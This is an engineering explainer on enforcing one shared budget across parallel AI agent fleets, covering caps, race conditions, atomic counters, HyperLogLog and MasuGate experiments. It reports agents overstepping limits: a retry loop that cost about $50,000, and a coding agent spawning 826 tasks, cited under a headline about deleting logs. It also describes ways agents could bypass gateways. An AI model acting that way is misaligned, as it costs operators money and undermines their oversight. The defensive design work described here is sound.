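# Fleet-wide limits on AI agents: enforcing one budget across many parallel instances

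## Why limits on single agents do not limit the fleet

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by calling tools. It can read files, query databases, send messages or make payments, and it uses each result to choose the next step. Many companies now run many agents at once. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security consultancy, describes organisations that deploy "distributed autonomous systems" to call other software, adjust production settings and analyse operating data. Such a company will often want a fleet-wide limit, which is a ceiling on what all its agents together spend, send, access or change in a day. This is harder to enforce than a limit on one agent because it needs a single count for many programs that act at the same time.

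### Instances, fleets and gateways

An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own conversation and tool calls. Two hundred instances may run the same model under the same instructions, but each works only from its own conversation. A payment that one instance makes does not appear in another's conversation unless someone builds a channel for it.

An instance can also start other instances, called subagents, and give them parts of its task. Zhou and Zhang point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) that each subagent may have its own identity and credentials, and that it can keep working after its parent has changed the plan. For the purpose of a limit, a subagent counts as another instance. The fleet is all the instances that one organisation runs under one deployment and one shared limit.

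A limit also needs a gateway, a service that can refuse the agents' calls before they reach the bank, the mail server or the database. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a checkpoint of this kind for mixed fleets in *OpenAgentFlow*. It intercepts each action after an agent has planned it and before it takes effect. It also keeps its records outside the agents, so its decisions are based on what passed through it rather than on what agents report about themselves. A gateway can limit only the actions that pass through it. If an instance can pay with a company card number saved in a browser profile, that payment bypasses the gateway and isn't counted.

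Some actions, such as deleting a production database, cause harm even if they happen once, while others cause harm only when repeated many times. One unsolicited email to a stranger is harmless, but sending 50,000 in an afternoon can put a company's domain on spam blocklists and perhaps breach marketing law. Similarly, an instance that opens one customer's record to answer a question is doing its job, but if 200 instances together open every record, they have in effect copied the customer database.

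Chen and colleagues give a related example. An accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent works the figures into a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to an outside customer. Each step is ordinary, and none of the agents has to be malicious. The example concerns where data ends up rather than how much the agents do, but the same problem applies to totals, because a check on one agent's actions cannot detect a harm that arises only from the agents' combined actions.

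### The arithmetic of per-instance caps

Take a company that runs 200 instances for purchasing, customer support and sales. It sets three daily fleet-wide limits: $10,000 in payments, 5,000 external emails and 20,000 distinct customer records. ("Distinct" means that a record counts once even if several instances read it.)

The obvious way to enforce the payment limit is to cap each instance. A cap of this kind is cheap, because an instance's own spending is the only number it requires, and the software that runs the instance already has that number. Suppose that a busy purchasing instance sometimes has good reason to spend several hundred dollars in a day, and that the company therefore sets the cap at $500. The most that the fleet can then spend is

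200 × $500 = $100,000,

ten times the limit. No instance has broken a rule when this happens, and no per-instance check raises an error. On most days the total stays far lower, because most instances spend little. The $500 cap is in effect a bet that they will never all be busy together.

The company can remove the bet by dividing the limit equally. Each instance gets $50, so the fleet cannot spend more than $10,000. The corresponding caps are 25 emails and 100 records. But equal division can block legitimate purchases even when the fleet has enough budget for them. Suppose that one day 20 instances each have $400 of legitimate purchases to make and the other 180 have $5 each. Total demand is $8,900, which is within the limit. Under the $50 cap, the busy instances stop after spending $1,000 in total and the quiet ones spend $900. The fleet leaves $7,000 of legitimate purchases undone and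 $8,100 of its budget unused. This unused money is stranded budget, meaning money held by instances that do not need it while others are refused.

No uniform cap solves both problems. If each of *N* instances has a cap of *c*, the fleet is guaranteed to stay within a limit *L* only if *N* × *c* ≤ *L*, which here means a cap of $50 or less. The busy instances need a cap of at least $400. Unequal caps would work (20 instances at $400 and 180 at $10 come to $9,800), but only if someone can predict in the morning which instances will be busy.

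The calculation also assumes that *N* is fixed at 200, which is seldom true. The most the fleet can spend in a day depends on how many instances start that day, not how many run at once. If each instance runs for an hour and is then replaced by one with a new $50 allowance, 4,800 instances start in a day and the cap permits $240,000. Subagents also increase *N*. If each of the 200 instances starts four subagents and the software gives each subagent its own $50 cap, the fleet has 1,000 instances and may spend $50,000. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that one prompt to a coding agent started 826 child tasks at an estimated total cost of $78,000, or about $94 a task. A $100 cap on each task could have allowed most of that spending.

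An operator can close part of this gap by making a parent agent and its subagents share one cap. But those agents then need a common count of their usage, which is the fleet's problem on a smaller scale. A product's labels are also an unreliable guide, since a cap labelled "organisation" on a settings page may not be a shared pool.

### Rates, totals and alerts

Engineers use the word "limit" for several different controls. A rate limit restricts how fast actions may follow one another, for example ten emails a minute. A cumulative limit restricts the total over a longer period, such as 5,000 emails a day. A rate limit does not necessarily keep the total within the cumulative limit. At ten emails a minute, a fleet can send 14,400 a day, almost three times the daily limit. To guarantee the daily total, the rate limit would have to be three a minute, and a batch of 600 invoices would then take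 more than three hours to send. A cumulative limit alone would let the fleet send all 5,000 emails in the first minute of the day.

A daily total is mathematically a rate limit with a very long window, but the long window makes counting errors more serious. A rate limiter discards its old counts after seconds or minutes, so an error soon stops mattering. An error in a daily total lasts until midnight, and the fleet either overspends by that amount or loses that much of its budget.

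Hard limits also differ from alerts. A hard limit blocks any action that would exceed it, while an alert lets the action through and notifies somebody. Many controls called "budgets" are alerts, or act too late to work as limits. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes how Jesse Davies, an Australian consultant, set a budget of about $7 on a cloud account and woke to a bill of about $18,400. An attacker, not an agent, had caused the charges by finding a forgotten access key and sending more than 60,000 requests. The charges ran past both the budget and a $1,400 spending cap.

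Agents can spend at that pace without an attacker. One of several reported overruns of agent budgets comes from the Mandiant report. Pogorelec (2026) covered it for a security news site in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) used that coverage to set out the sequence of events in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. An international financial company was using an agent to clear up discrepancies in its accounts, and the agent could both read and change the company's billing databases. The agent met a corrupted null value (a damaged entry in a field that should have been empty), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. Instead of stopping or passing the record to a person, the agent kept retrying in a loop, and every attempt set off more paid calls. In under an hour it made over 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in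 cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

Those figures work out to more than four calls a second, a little over $3 a call, and at least $830 a minute. If someone reads an alert after ten minutes, the calls have already cost more than $8,000. Churchill, whose firm runs a fleet of agents, concludes that the check has to come before each billable action, and that an agent should have both a cumulative budget and a cap on its call rate.

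This incident involved only one agent, and a $500 cap on that instance would have stopped it after about 150 calls, in just over half a minute. But if 200 instances fell into the same loop at the same pace, they would spend about $2,800 a second and pass a $10,000 fleet limit in less than four seconds, while each was still far below its $500 cap. This is an extrapolation from the single case, though a plausible one for copies of one model that all read the same damaged ledger.

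### Why a shared count is difficult

The remedy is a shared counter, a stored record of how much of a fleet-wide limit the fleet has used. Before an action, the gateway reads the counter, checks that the recorded total plus the new amount is within the limit, and if so adds the amount to the counter. The 20 busy purchasing instances can then spend their $8,000, because the gateway checks the fleet's total instead of each instance's.

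Researchers have built similar budget checks for agents, but not always for agents that act simultaneously. Zhou and Zhang describe a scheme called Bounded Agents, which records a session's history and budgets and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its formal result assumes that the system decides on actions one at a time, which may not hold when two hundred instances run in parallel. Suppose the fleet's limit is $10,000, the counter reads $9,900, and two instances each request a $100 payment at the same moment through different gateway machines. Both machines read $9,900 and approve the payment, so the fleet spends $10,100. In this fault, called a check-then-act race, two actions pass on the same reading of the counter before the system has recorded either. The amount by which the fleet's total exceeds its limit, here $100, is called the overshoot.

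To prevent it, every machine that reads the counter must get the latest value, including whatever another machine added an instant ago. Computer scientists call this property consistency, in the strict sense of the term. It is easy to provide when one machine holds the counter and handles requests in order, but each action then has to wait for an answer, a delay called latency. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the counter is in Virginia and half of the fleet runs in Frankfurt, some 6,500 kilometres away, the round trip for each check from Frankfurt takes at least 65 milliseconds. Better software cannot reduce that minimum. The whole fleet's requests also have to pass through one queue, which gets longer as the fleet grows.

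The company can avoid the wait by keeping a copy of the counter in Frankfurt, where a check takes perhaps a millisecond. But the copy will not include any spending in Virginia since the last exchange. If the two sites exchange counts every five seconds, the 200 looping instances could pass the whole day's limit between exchanges. Keeping the copy more current requires more frequent messages across the ocean. In the extreme case, Frankfurt has to confirm every action with the Virginia site first, which brings back the original wait.

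Sometimes the messages do not arrive at all. A partition is a network fault that leaves groups of machines running but unable to reach each other. Suppose the fleet has spent $6,000 of its $10,000 daily budget when the link between the two sites fails. The Frankfurt instances still work and can reach the bank and the mail server, but they cannot reach the shared count. If the Frankfurt gateway refuses every payment, 100 instances stop buying although $4,000 of the budget remains. If it keeps approving payments against the last count it received, it and the Virginia gateway can each approve another $4,000, bringing the day's total to $14,000.

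## What is counted: money, messages and records

In the examples so far, the shared counter has mostly held a dollar total. The company also wants to limit emails and customer records, which a dollar counter cannot do. Microsoft's bulk-mail service, High Volume Email, costs $42 per million recipients, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft adds high-volume email sending to Exchange Online*. At that price, 50,000 emails cost $2.10, far too little to trip a spending limit.

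*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore treats an agent's budget as a vector, meaning a list of separate quantities. Each has its own unit, smallest step and rule for the most that one action may use. An agent cannot exchange one quantity for another without separate permission, so a fleet with $3,000 left cannot turn it into extra emails. The three counters also have to work differently, mainly because the gateway can determine the size of an action at a different moment for each.

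### Money

A payment request includes the amount to be paid. If an instance requests a $340 payment to a supplier, the gateway can compare $340 with the remaining budget before any money moves.

The exact cost of a call to a language model is unknown until the call ends. Providers charge by the token (a piece of text, often a short word) and usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. The gateway can count the input tokens beforehand, but nobody knows the length of the answer until the model stops. At assumed prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a request with 20,000 input tokens costs $0.10 before the model writes anything. An answer of 200 tokens brings the total to $0.105, and an answer of 8,000 tokens brings it to $0.30.

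The gateway can either set aside the highest possible cost in advance, which is called a reservation, or charge the actual cost afterwards. *Spend*, part of Pydantic's documentation for its Python agent library, describes a budget tool that charges afterwards. The tool adds the price of each response to a counter when the response ends. Pydantic promises only that no new request starts once the budget is spent, so requests already in progress still finish and can push spending over the limit. With 200 instances and $0.30 a call, the excess could reach $60, which is small against a $10,000 limit. If each action were a $400 purchase, it could reach $80,000.

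Charging afterwards also depends on a correct price table. Pydantic's tool takes its prices from a public registry and calculates the cost of each response separately, because discounts for reused input and for volume apply to single requests. The registry doesn't cover models that a company hosts itself or rates it has negotiated. If the company has a 20% discount and nobody enters it, the counter reaches $10,000 when the real bill is $8,000.

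Even rounding can bias the total. If a small call costs 12.4 millionths of a dollar and the counter stores whole millionths, it records 12 and loses about 3%. Agents tend to repeat requests of nearly the same size, so these errors add up instead of cancelling out. Pydantic's tool stores whole billionths of a dollar for this reason.

The provider's own figures determine what the company pays, but providers compile usage reports after the fact, so a report cannot stop a looping agent's next request. The company can use the reports to correct the gateway's count later, and some correction is nearly always necessary. If a program stops reading a streamed answer halfway, the provider still bills for the tokens, but Pydantic's tool never receives the finished response and records nothing. The tool overcounts when a cache supplies an answer without calling the provider, because it still counts the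 answer at the normal price.

### Messages

One email to a mailing list with 1,000 members is one send but reaches 1,000 recipients. If the company limits email to avoid spam complaints, it has to count recipients, because a limit of 5,000 sends would let the fleet deliver five million emails through that list.

Microsoft enforces an organisation-wide limit of this kind in Exchange Online, its hosted email service. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) sets a ceiling on the external recipients that a tenant (one organisation's account) can reach in 24 hours. For a tenant with *n* paid email licences, the ceiling is

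500 × *n*^0.7 + 9,500.

Because the exponent is below 1, each additional licence raises the tenant ceiling by less than the one before. Microsoft separately limits each mailbox to 10,000 recipients a day, according to its *Exchange Online limits*. The table compares the tenant ceiling with the total that the mailbox limits alone would allow if each licence had one mailbox.

| Licences | Tenant ceiling per day | Sum of mailbox limits |
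|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 22,059 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 72,446 | 10,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 324,979 | 100,000,000 |

In one real mail service, the individual mailbox limits for a tenant with 1,000 licences add up to 138 times the limit for the whole tenant. Per-instance caps on AI agents can exceed a fleet-wide limit in the same way.

Microsoft phased in enforcement by tenant size, from small tenants in April 2025 to the largest in April 2026. *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026) then announced tighter rules for new and trial accounts, with a rollout due to finish by the end of November 2026. A new tenant gets 10% of its normal ceiling for the first 30 days and 25% for the next 30. The limit for trial tenants drops from 5,000 recipients a day to 500. Free education licences now count for much less than paid ones, but the standard formula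 stays the same.

The 24-hour period is a sliding window. In Microsoft's example, a tenant with a limit of 10,000 external recipients emails 6,000 people at 6 a.m. and 4,000 at 3 p.m. It can't email anyone else outside the organisation until 6 a.m. the next day, when the first 6,000 drop out of the window. Pydantic's tool instead starts a new counter each calendar day. This is simpler, but a fleet with a daily limit of 5,000 emails could send 5,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another 5,000 two minutes later. A sliding window prevents this but requires a record of when each email was sent.

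An email to a group also counts differently toward Microsoft's two limits. For the tenant ceiling, Exchange expands the group, including any groups inside it, and counts every external member. For the mailbox limit, it counts a group in the organisation's shared address book as one recipient. Both limits count a recipient again for each email, so 1,000 emails to one customer use 1,000 of each allowance.

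A retry can send the same message twice. Suppose the mail server accepts an email but its confirmation gets lost, so the instance asks the gateway to send the email again. Without a way to detect the duplicate, the customer receives two emails and the counter should show two. Zhu and Wang give each operation a stable key, an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so that the gateway can hold back the duplicate and count one email. The key has to come from the step in the task, not from the email's text, because a language model may word its second attempt differently.

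A repeated model call, however, usually costs money again. The agent in the Mandiant case kept retrying one damaged record, and a counter that treated those attempts as a single action would have missed nearly all of the $50,000. A repeated report of the same charge should count only once, for example when software recovers from a crash and processes a stored response a second time. Pydantic's tool gives each response a token and, by default, ignores repeats for up to an hour, then counts them again. Pydantic accepts this overcounting because a limit that trips early does less damage than one that trips late.

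### Distinct records

A single query can return one customer or the whole customer table, so the gateway has to count records rather than queries. The count isn't available until the query has run, but the gateway can hold the result and release it only if the number of records fits within the limit. Holding back a model's answer can't prevent overspending in the same way, because the provider has already charged for the answer by the time it can be measured.

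The harder problem is overlap. If one instance reads 300 records and another reads 300, of which 120 are the same, the fleet has seen 480 distinct records and not 600. For two sets *A* and *B*,

distinct total = |*A*| + |*B*| − |*A* ∩ *B*|,

and the last term, the number of records in both sets, cannot be worked out from the two counts. The sum is always a safe upper bound, but often a useless one. If 200 instances all consult the same 500 records, the sum is 100,000, five times the company's limit of 20,000, while the fleet has seen only 500.

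An exact count of distinct records requires a shared set of their identifiers. At 16 bytes each, 20,000 identifiers take up 320 kilobytes, which is trivial for one limit. Storage or network traffic grows if the company keeps a separate set for every fleet, table and day, counts hundreds of millions of items, or has many sites that repeatedly send one another their full sets. In those cases, engineers often use a sketch, a small summary from which a program can estimate the number of distinct items.

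The best-known sketch of this kind is HyperLogLog, which Flajolet, Fusy and colleagues (2007), in *HyperLogLog*, designed for very large data streams. It works as follows:

1. A hash function turns each record's identifier into a string of bits that looks random. The same record always gives the same string.
2. The first 11 bits select one of 2,048 registers, which are small stored numbers that begin at 0.
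3. In the remaining bits, the program finds the position of the first 1. If they begin 0001, the position is 4.
4. The register keeps the largest position it has received.

Reading a record again changes nothing, because it maps to the same register and the same position. New records raise the register values slowly. Half of all strings have their first 1 at position 1, a quarter at position 2, and one in 1,024 at position 10. A register that holds 10 has therefore probably received about a thousand different records.

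One register gives a very rough guess, so the program combines all of them. If *m* is the number of registers and *M* the value in each, the estimate is

*E* = α × *m* × (harmonic mean of 2^*M*).

The harmonic mean is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and it keeps a few very high registers from dominating the result. The constant α, about 0.72 here, corrects a systematic bias. If the harmonic mean is 13.5, the estimate is about 19,900 records. For totals below 2.5 × *m*, which is 5,120 records here, the original method switches to a formula based on how many registers are still 0. In *New cardinality estimation algorithms for HyperLogLog sketches*, Ertl (2017) found larger errors around that switch and derived an estimator that avoids them.

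The standard error, the typical size of the relative error, is 1.04/√*m*, where *m* is the number of registers. With 2,048 registers it is about 2.3%, and Flajolet and colleagues give the size of the sketch as 1.5 kilobytes. They expect the estimate to fall within one standard error of the true value 65% of the time, within two 95% of the time and within three 99% of the time.

Sketches from different sites are also easy to combine. For each register, the program keeps the larger of the two values. *HyperLogLogLog* (2022) describes the result as the same sketch that one site would have built from all the records, provided that both sites use the same hash function. If Frankfurt's sketch arrives in Virginia twice, the second merge doesn't change the estimate, whereas adding Frankfurt's ordinary count twice would count its records twice. If a message gets lost, the next sketch from that site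 will include the records it covered.

A 2.3% standard error makes a hard limit difficult to enforce, though, because it amounts to about 460 records at 20,000. If the gateway stops when the estimate reaches 20,000, the fleet will have exceeded the limit about half the time, and about one time in 40 it will have done so by more than 960 records. The company can make overshoot rare by stopping at an estimate of roughly 18,600, three standard errors below the limit, but then about 1,400 records of the allowance usually go unused. Using 65,536 registers reduces the error to 0.4% and the margin to about 240 records, but no number of registers can guarantee that the fleet stays within the limit.

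HyperLogLog also usually can't show whether a record is new, which matters once the allowance is used up. An instance should still be able to reopen a record that the fleet has already read, since that adds nothing to the distinct total. An exact set shows which records are new, but in a sketch, a new record with an ordinary hash leaves its register unchanged, just as an old record does. For 20,000 customer records, the 320-kilobyte exact set is the better choice. Sketches suit alerts and very large totals, where an error of a few per cent doesn't matter.

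The error formula also assumes that records are chosen independently of their hash values. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (2024) presents attacks that use earlier estimates to assemble sets for which the estimate is 40% too high or too low. An ordinary optimisation process that follows the estimates could pick such a set by accident, so it would be prudent not to show agents a running estimate of their remaining record budget.

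### Attribution and paths around the gateway

Each measurement must also be added to the right counter, which is harder when subagents have their own identities. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) adapts a method from operating systems. The software that runs the agents treats each one as a process, records which process started which, and accounts for resources along the resulting tree, so a subagent's spending can count toward its parent's budget and the fleet's. Zhu and Wang consider a fleet that isn't a tree, because a specialist agent works for two parents at once. If both parents report its $50 purchase, the fleet's counter rises by $100, so each action needs one identifier that the counter accepts only once.

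Identity tokens solve only part of the problem. Zhu and Wang review several proposals for signed tokens that pass from agent to agent and show who is acting for whom. One proposal, AIP, lets a token carry a dollar ceiling, but the ceiling applies to each token separately and doesn't track how much has been spent. Two subagents can each hold a valid $100 token when the fleet has only $100 left. The gateway can use the token to identify which counter to charge, but it still has to look up the balance.

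If a support fleet and a sales fleet use the same key for a model provider, the provider's bill shows one total for both. The gateway should therefore identify the fleet from the authenticated connection, not from a label the agent writes into its request. Some attribution rules are conventions that an operator has to look up. For example, when one Exchange user sends from another's mailbox, Microsoft counts the message against the sending user's limit, not the mailbox owner's.

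When a fleet uses several providers, each one counts only its own traffic. Suppose the company wants to spend at most $10,000 a day on model calls and sets a $5,000 cap with each of three providers. If the fleet spends $4,000 with each, it stays under every cap but spends $12,000 in total. To enforce the $10,000 limit, the gateway has to convert every provider's charges into one unit and add them to one counter.

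None of this catches actions that bypass the gateway, such as payments with a saved card number, so the count comes out too low. Microsoft's tenant ceiling has similar gaps by design, since it excludes automatic replies and all mail sent through High Volume Email or Azure Communication Services, another bulk-mail service. Microsoft said it exempted High Volume Email because the service was for internal recipients. But Touil (2026) reports in *Microsoft HVE to Send Transactional Email to External Recipients* that it will also reach external ones, with a preview in December 2026 and general release in March 2027. Unless Microsoft changes the exemption, an agent with access to the service could then email customers without using any of the tenant's allowance.

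Zhang argues that the limit should be checked in the operation that touches the resource, not in a wrapper around it. If only the agent's email tool checks the limit, an agent that can run shell commands may be able to connect to the mail server directly. To prevent this, a company can keep the passwords and keys in the gateway, so that agents never hold them, and have the bank, mail server and database accept connections only from the gateway. The company also has to look for copies of the data, because an instance can read last night's export of the customer table without querying the database.

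Comparing the gateway's totals with the provider's invoice, the mail server's log and the database's access log will reveal many of the remaining paths around the gateway, but only after the fleet has used them.

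## One exact shared counter and what it costs

Even if every payment passes through the gateway and the gateway knows each amount in advance, another request can arrive after the gateway compares an amount with the recorded total but before it adds that amount. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives a minimal example. A team may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, one from Alice's account and the other from Bob's. Either transfer fits the budget, but together they bring the total to 11.

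The faulty code is short, and each line looks reasonable:

```
spent = read_counter(team)
if spent + amount <= limit:
    make_transfer(amount)
    add_to_counter(team, amount)
```

If two copies of this code both run the first line before either reaches the last, both read 9 and both transfers go through.

The transfers change different accounts, so a database that only stops two writers from changing the same account does not delay either one. In this version the counter ends at 11, so an accountant can find the excess later. If the last line instead stores the sum each copy calculated, both copies write 10, and the counter matches the limit even though the team has spent 11.

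On a web server, the gap between the test and the record often lasts milliseconds. With an agent, it can include a model call, a bank's response or a person's decision, so many more actions fit into it. A more careful model can't close the gap. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports tests of agents built with LangChain, a programming library for agents, on tasks in which permission changed after the first check. A second check at the moment of writing blocked 28 writes in 23 runs. LangChain's ordinary path carried out all 28 without valid permission. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so it could not have intervened.

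*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that extra checks by each agent on its own spending don't help either when two or more agents share a budget. An exact limit therefore needs one record of the total or a budget divided among the agents in advance.

### Testing and adding in one step

The repair is to make the test and the addition indivisible, or "atomic", so that no other request can change the counter between them. In a relational database, one statement is enough:

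```sql
UPDATE budget
SET    spent = spent + 1
WHERE  team = 'research'
  AND  spent + 1 <= daily_limit;
```

The database locks the row while changing it, so agent B's statement waits until A's change is final. B's statement then tests the condition against the new value of 10 and changes nothing. The database returns the number of rows each statement changed. The gateway allows the transfer if that number is 1 and refuses it if the number is 0.

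Many companies keep such counters in Redis, a data store that works in memory and can run small scripts:

```
try_spend(amount, limit):
    spent = GET spent_today, or 0
    if spent + amount > limit:
        return "refuse"
    INCRBY spent_today amount
    return "allow"
```

Redis finishes one script before it starts another command. Without the script, each command is still atomic, but other clients' commands can run between them, causing the race condition again. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) uses a script for a sliding window, which has to delete expired entries, count the rest and insert the new one in a single step.

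Some programmers avoid the script by adding the amount first and subtracting it if the total is too high. This never overshoots the limit, but it can reject payments that would fit within it. If the counter stands at $9,900, a request for $500 briefly raises it to $10,400, and the gateway rejects a $50 payment that arrives at that moment.

A third method is a serializable transaction, which suits decisions that depend on several stored facts. The database guarantees the same outcome as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. If two transactions conflict, the database may have to cancel one, and the program must then start again from the first read. A bank payment doesn't belong inside such a transaction, because the database can undo changes to its own rows but not the payment, so a retry could pay twice.

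One action may also have to pass several limits. If the gateway adds to the dollar counter and then finds the email counter full, it has to undo that addition. The simplest solution is to keep all the fleet's totals in one row and test them in one conditional update. If the totals are in separate rows, every transaction should lock the rows in the same order. Otherwise one transaction can hold the dollar row and wait for the email row while another does the reverse, and neither can continue.

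A lock inside one program prevents races only within that program. Kalyanasundaram, Panchalingam and colleagues, in *Load Balancer Filter-Based Approach To Enable Distributed API Rate Limiting*, describe two sources of races in a rate limiter. One client's requests can arrive through different load balancers (machines that distribute traffic), and each load balancer can run several worker processes. The indivisible step must therefore happen in the store that all these processes share.

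Even when a system has formal proofs, the operator may still have to handle this step. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a permission checker with a machine-checked core, but its formal results, like the one for Bounded Agents, assume one call at a time.

### What counts as correct enforcement

A sum is the simplest kind of shared state. A rule may also depend on stock levels, a customer's past refunds or an approval that somebody can withdraw. Peng and Wu define a property called policy-state serializability that covers all of these. A set of overlapping actions has this property if it is equivalent to taking the actions one at a time in some order, with every decision following the rules as they apply at that point.

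The policy state *S* contains all the facts that the rules consult. For action *i*, let *Sᵢ* be the state just before it and *rᵢ* the request. The decision is

*dᵢ* = *Pᵢ*(*rᵢ*, *Qᵢ*(*Sᵢ*, *rᵢ*)),

where *Qᵢ* picks out the facts that the rule needs and *Pᵢ* is the rule, which returns "allow" or "deny". The next state is

*Sᵢ₊₁* = *Eᵢ*(*Sᵢ*, *rᵢ*) if *dᵢ* is "allow", and *Sᵢ₊₁* = *Sᵢ* if it is "deny",

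where *Eᵢ* is the action's effect. In the credit example, *Q* returns the 9 credits spent and the limit of 10, *P* tests whether 9 + 1 ≤ 10, and *E* adds 1.

The sequence must also respect real time, so an action that finished before another began has to come first. It must produce the same effects and final state as the real run. The race fails this definition because, whichever transfer comes first, the other starts from a total of 10 and the rule denies it, although both transfers went through in the real run.

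Peng and Wu built a system called MasuGate to enforce the property. It divides the policy state into named scopes, such as "the research team's budget". For each action it protects every scope that the rule reads (*Rᴾ*) and every scope that the effect reads or writes (*Rᴱ* and *Wᴱ*):

*Rᴾ* ∪ *Rᴱ* ∪ *Wᴱ* ⊆ protected scopes.

The paper proves that this is sufficient by treating each allowed action as happening when its effect becomes final, and each refusal as happening when MasuGate records it. No other action can have changed the relevant facts between the test and that moment, so the rule would still give the same result. The proof assumes that the programmer has declared every scope and that nothing changes the budget outside MasuGate. A script that edits the budget table directly would break the guarantee.

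### What Peng and Wu measured

The prototype stored its data in PostgreSQL, a relational database, and ran on one machine with a laptop processor. Most results are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

The first experiment used the 9-of-10 race. Unprotected code approved both transfers, and so did the policy language Cedar when the researchers included the current total in the request. MasuGate approved one and refused the other. The researchers then sent 256 transfers against a budget with room for 50. On average, the unprotected code let through 79.4 and Cedar 80.8, about 60% over the limit. A global lock, a hand-written database transaction and both versions of MasuGate let through exactly 50. Cedar applied its rule correctly every time, but the total it received was out of date by the time the transfer took effect.

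The second experiment measured speed, with 32 clients making 512 transfers across 16 separate budgets. It compared MasuGate with a global lock, which admits one transfer at a time even when transfers use different budgets. With no extra work in the protected step, MasuGate handled 88.9 transfers a second, about 13% fewer than the global lock. When each transfer also did 10 milliseconds of work in that step, MasuGate handled 86.4 a second and the global lock 52.7. With that added work, the hand-written transaction was slightly faster than MasuGate.

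The experiments on human approval used a simulated reviewer who took one second. One transfer waited for approval while 16 others used different budgets and one competing transfer needed the same budget. When the system held a global lock during the wait, the approval stayed valid but none of the 16 other transfers could finish. When it released the lock and checked the budget again afterwards, all 16 finished, but the competing transfer had already used the money and the approved transfer failed. Locking only the affected budget solved both problems, although the competing transfer waited about a second before it was refused. Setting the money aside also solved both problems, and the competing transfer was refused immediately.

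A larger version had 64 clients and up to 64 teams, and 10% of the transfers needed approval. Rechecking the budget after the wait invalidated every pending approval, while holding the budget or setting money aside invalidated none. Every approval failed the recheck because the experiment was designed so that competitors used up the budget during each wait. A fleet with plenty of budget left would lose few approvals. Protecting the approvals also slowed the prototype. At 64 teams, only 7.5% of unrelated transfers finished within the second when it held whole budgets, and 12.4% when it set money aside.

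Peng and Wu also changed the spending rules in five ways, for example by adding a limit per agent or replacing a 24-hour window with a seven-day one. MasuGate required changes to 18 lines of policy and 4 lines of trusted code, while hand-written transactions required changes to 22 lines of trusted code. Line counts are a rough measure, but fewer changes to trusted code mean fewer chances to break the atomic step.

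The last experiment compared MasuGate with two existing tools, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) and Omnigent, on a simulated purchasing process. Each of 256 workflows chose an item and checked its cost, the team budget, the stock and whether the order needed approval. It then waited 50 milliseconds for simulated reasoning, or a second for approval, before recording the order. The busiest team had spent 9,000 of its 10,000 units, which left enough for one order.

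| System | Orders completed | Valid orders | Approvals still valid / approvals created |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGT | 71.6 | 59.0 | 11.6 / 14.2 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 1.6 / 20.8 |
| MasuGate, test repeated at the end | 70.6 | 70.6 | 4.4 / 4.4 |
| MasuGate, money set aside | 70.6 | 70.6 | 13.8 / 13.8 |

AGT never exceeded the daily cost limit, because its built-in cost guard checks and updates the total in one step before the wait. But in every run it exceeded one team's budget and oversold one item. The researchers had set up the team-budget and stock checks to run before the wait, and the matching database changes to run after it. Omnigent exceeded cost limits, team budgets and stock. The comparison shows mainly that a tool protects the totals it checks and updates in one step. A company that connected AGT's other checks to the database differently could get a better result.

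All these workloads were scripted, with no live language model, and they used one database. Half of the workflows went to the busiest teams and items, so the failure rates reflect the level of conflict chosen for the tests and can't predict how often a real fleet would overspend. The atomic step works the same way whether a script or a model sends the request, but real agents may retry, change their plans and send requests in bursts, and the experiments did not test how MasuGate handles that behavior.

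### One budget allows one update at a time

MasuGate outperformed the global lock because the transfers were spread over 16 budgets. Two random transfers had a 15 in 16 chance of using different budgets, so most pairs could run at the same time. A fleet-wide limit is a single budget that every payment changes, so a lock on that budget delays the same payments as a global lock would. With one budget, MasuGate would probably have been no faster than the global lock.

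If each action keeps the budget locked for *t* seconds, the whole fleet can complete at most

1/*t* actions a second.

The measurements roughly match this formula. With no extra work, the global lock allowed about 102 transfers a second, so the prototype itself took about 10 milliseconds per transfer. Adding 10 milliseconds of work to each transfer should reduce the rate to about 50 a second, and the measured rate was 52.7.

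Giving each task its own budget doesn't avoid the bound, because the total across tasks still needs a limit. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, therefore add one budget above all the tasks, and they acknowledge that this concentrates the shared state in a single service.

The rate therefore depends on how much work happens while the budget is locked. The first two durations below come from measurements discussed in this section, and the rest are assumptions.

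| Work done while the budget is locked | Time *t* | Most actions the fleet can complete |
|---|---|---|
| Counter check in Redis on the same machine | 0.06 ms | about 16,000 a second |
| Transfer in Peng and Wu's global-lock test | 19 ms | 53 a second |
| Payment request to a bank | 0.5 s | 2 a second |
| Model call | 5 s | 12 a minute |
| Human approval | 10 min | 6 an hour |

If the gateway locks the budget throughout each five-second model call, 200 instances can make no more calls than one instance working alone. Each gets a turn about every 17 minutes. The gateway should instead lock only the counter update:

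1. Test the budget and add the amount in one atomic step.
2. Release the counter and carry out the action.
3. If the action fails or costs less than expected, correct the counter in another atomic step.

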